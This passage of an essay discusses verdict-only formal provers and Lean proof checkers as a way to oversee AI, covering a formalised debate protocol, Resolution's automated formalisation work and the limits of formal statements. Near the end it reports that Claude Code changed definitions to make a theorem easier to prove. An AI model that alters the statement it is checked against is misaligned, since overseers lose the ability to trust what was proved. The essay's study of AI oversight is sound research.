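Verified proof checkers are another case where people could state a valuable theorem beforehand. By 2023, Carneiro had set out what a proof of lean4lean's soundness would require, and lean4lean already existed. A verdict alone would have been enough, since people benefit from the theorem by running the checker and don't need to study the proof.

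Con-leche fits the restricted design less well, because Claude wrote the checker along with its proof. Operators who want only verdicts from the AI have to write the program themselves. If the AI writes it, they receive far more than one bit. The theorem guarantees that the program accepts no bad proofs, but it doesn't cover anything else the program might do while it runs.

Google DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* relates more closely to supervising AI. In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge who could not have found the answer alone decides between them. The project proves in Lean that one set of rules for such debates is correct. One file defines the rules, the honest players and what "correct" means, so a reader can check what was proved without reading the proofs, which are in other files.

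The theorem is about ideal players. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, points out that debate is useless if ordinary training never produces such players. It expects its own theorems to be about simplified models too, and wants to test them experimentally even after proving them.

Resolution has also had AI agents formalise resolution of singularities, a theorem that shows how to replace shapes that have sharp points or crossings with smooth ones. Timaeus's approach to alignment uses the theorem to study how the errors a neural network makes in training relate to how well the network handles new data. According to *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026), a researcher and the agents first wrote a 112-page plan, and the agents then produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000.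 Resolution wanted the code so that its agents could use it in further proofs. A verdict alone would have been useless, because everyone already accepted the theorem.

### Asking the right question

Formal methods have a more general use in overseeing AI. Miranda used Fermat's Last Theorem to argue that people can check a short statement and leave the proof to a kernel. Miranda was replying to two colleagues. One worried that people skim and trust AI-generated text without understanding it. The other had met students who were sure of a result but could not explain it or catch errors in it. Miranda thinks formal checking becomes more important as AI arguments go beyond what experts can review informally.

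On this view, oversight mostly means asking the right question. Miranda suspects that people could in principle use mathematics to express almost everything they care about, including love, which would make the method very general.

An obvious objection is that a restricted prover leaves people with the hardest part, which is deciding what to prove. Miranda largely accepts this and doubts that people can delegate knowing what they want. Resolution, which is betting on automated research, likewise says that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions". It wrote in 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the judgment of the best human researchers about which theorems to prove.

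In August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that if AI were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, its speed would produce far more results. OpenAI released 722 papers two months later, so that argument is now weak. But the release was impressive mainly because it solved hundreds of open problems that people had posed, so it is much weaker evidence that AI can choose good questions.

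Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, go further and argue that no algorithm can reliably resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing. By their measure, this is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. They also argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not match its written proof. A mismatch matters to someone who wants to know whether the written argument is correct, but it does not affect the theorem as long as its formal statement is right. Their general result also leaves a person able to write one short statement correctly, because people can settle an ambiguity in their own question by deciding what they mean.

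The reply is therefore a good reason not to let an AI system translate a whole theory unsupervised, but not a reason to give up on formal oversight. If people already had to choose the question, a checker that relieves them of everything else is a large gain, though the gain shrinks as the statements get longer. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal, likewise says that statements people write by hand help most when they are short compared with the proofs. Its author had seen Claude Code change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove.

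### Which tasks suit a restricted prover

A system that returns only verdicts is most useful when people know the statement beforehand, can read it carefully and would act differently if they knew it was true.

| Task | Do people know the statement? | How much they must read | Value of a verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle a famous conjecture | Yes | Often a few lines, if a library has the definitions | High for mathematics, usually low for AI safety |
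| Settle a question that is holding up research, such as the one about natural latents | Yes | A few definitions | High, because researchers can build on the answer at once |
| Prove that an existing checker or debate protocol is correct | Yes | More, but only once per version | High, if the assumptions hold in practice |
| Formalise a known theorem for reuse | Yes | Depends on the theorem | Almost none, because people need the code |
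| Explain why a theorem is true | There is no statement to prove | The whole explanation | None |
| Prove that an AI system will do no harm | No, because "harm" has no accepted formal definition | Unknown | None until people agree on a definition |
| Find the right concepts for a new theory | No, because finding them is the task | All the new definitions | None |

The last three rows include much of what people most want from AI safety research, so Bob's objection still holds for them. But the second and third rows show that "useless" was too strong.

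The proposal to formalise AI safety research could add to those rows. Researchers would write their conjectures in Lean now and use large amounts of AI computing to settle them later. Funding for this kind of work has become easier to find. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes Resolution's plans to use AI for much of its theoretical research, with a small budget for funding other groups.
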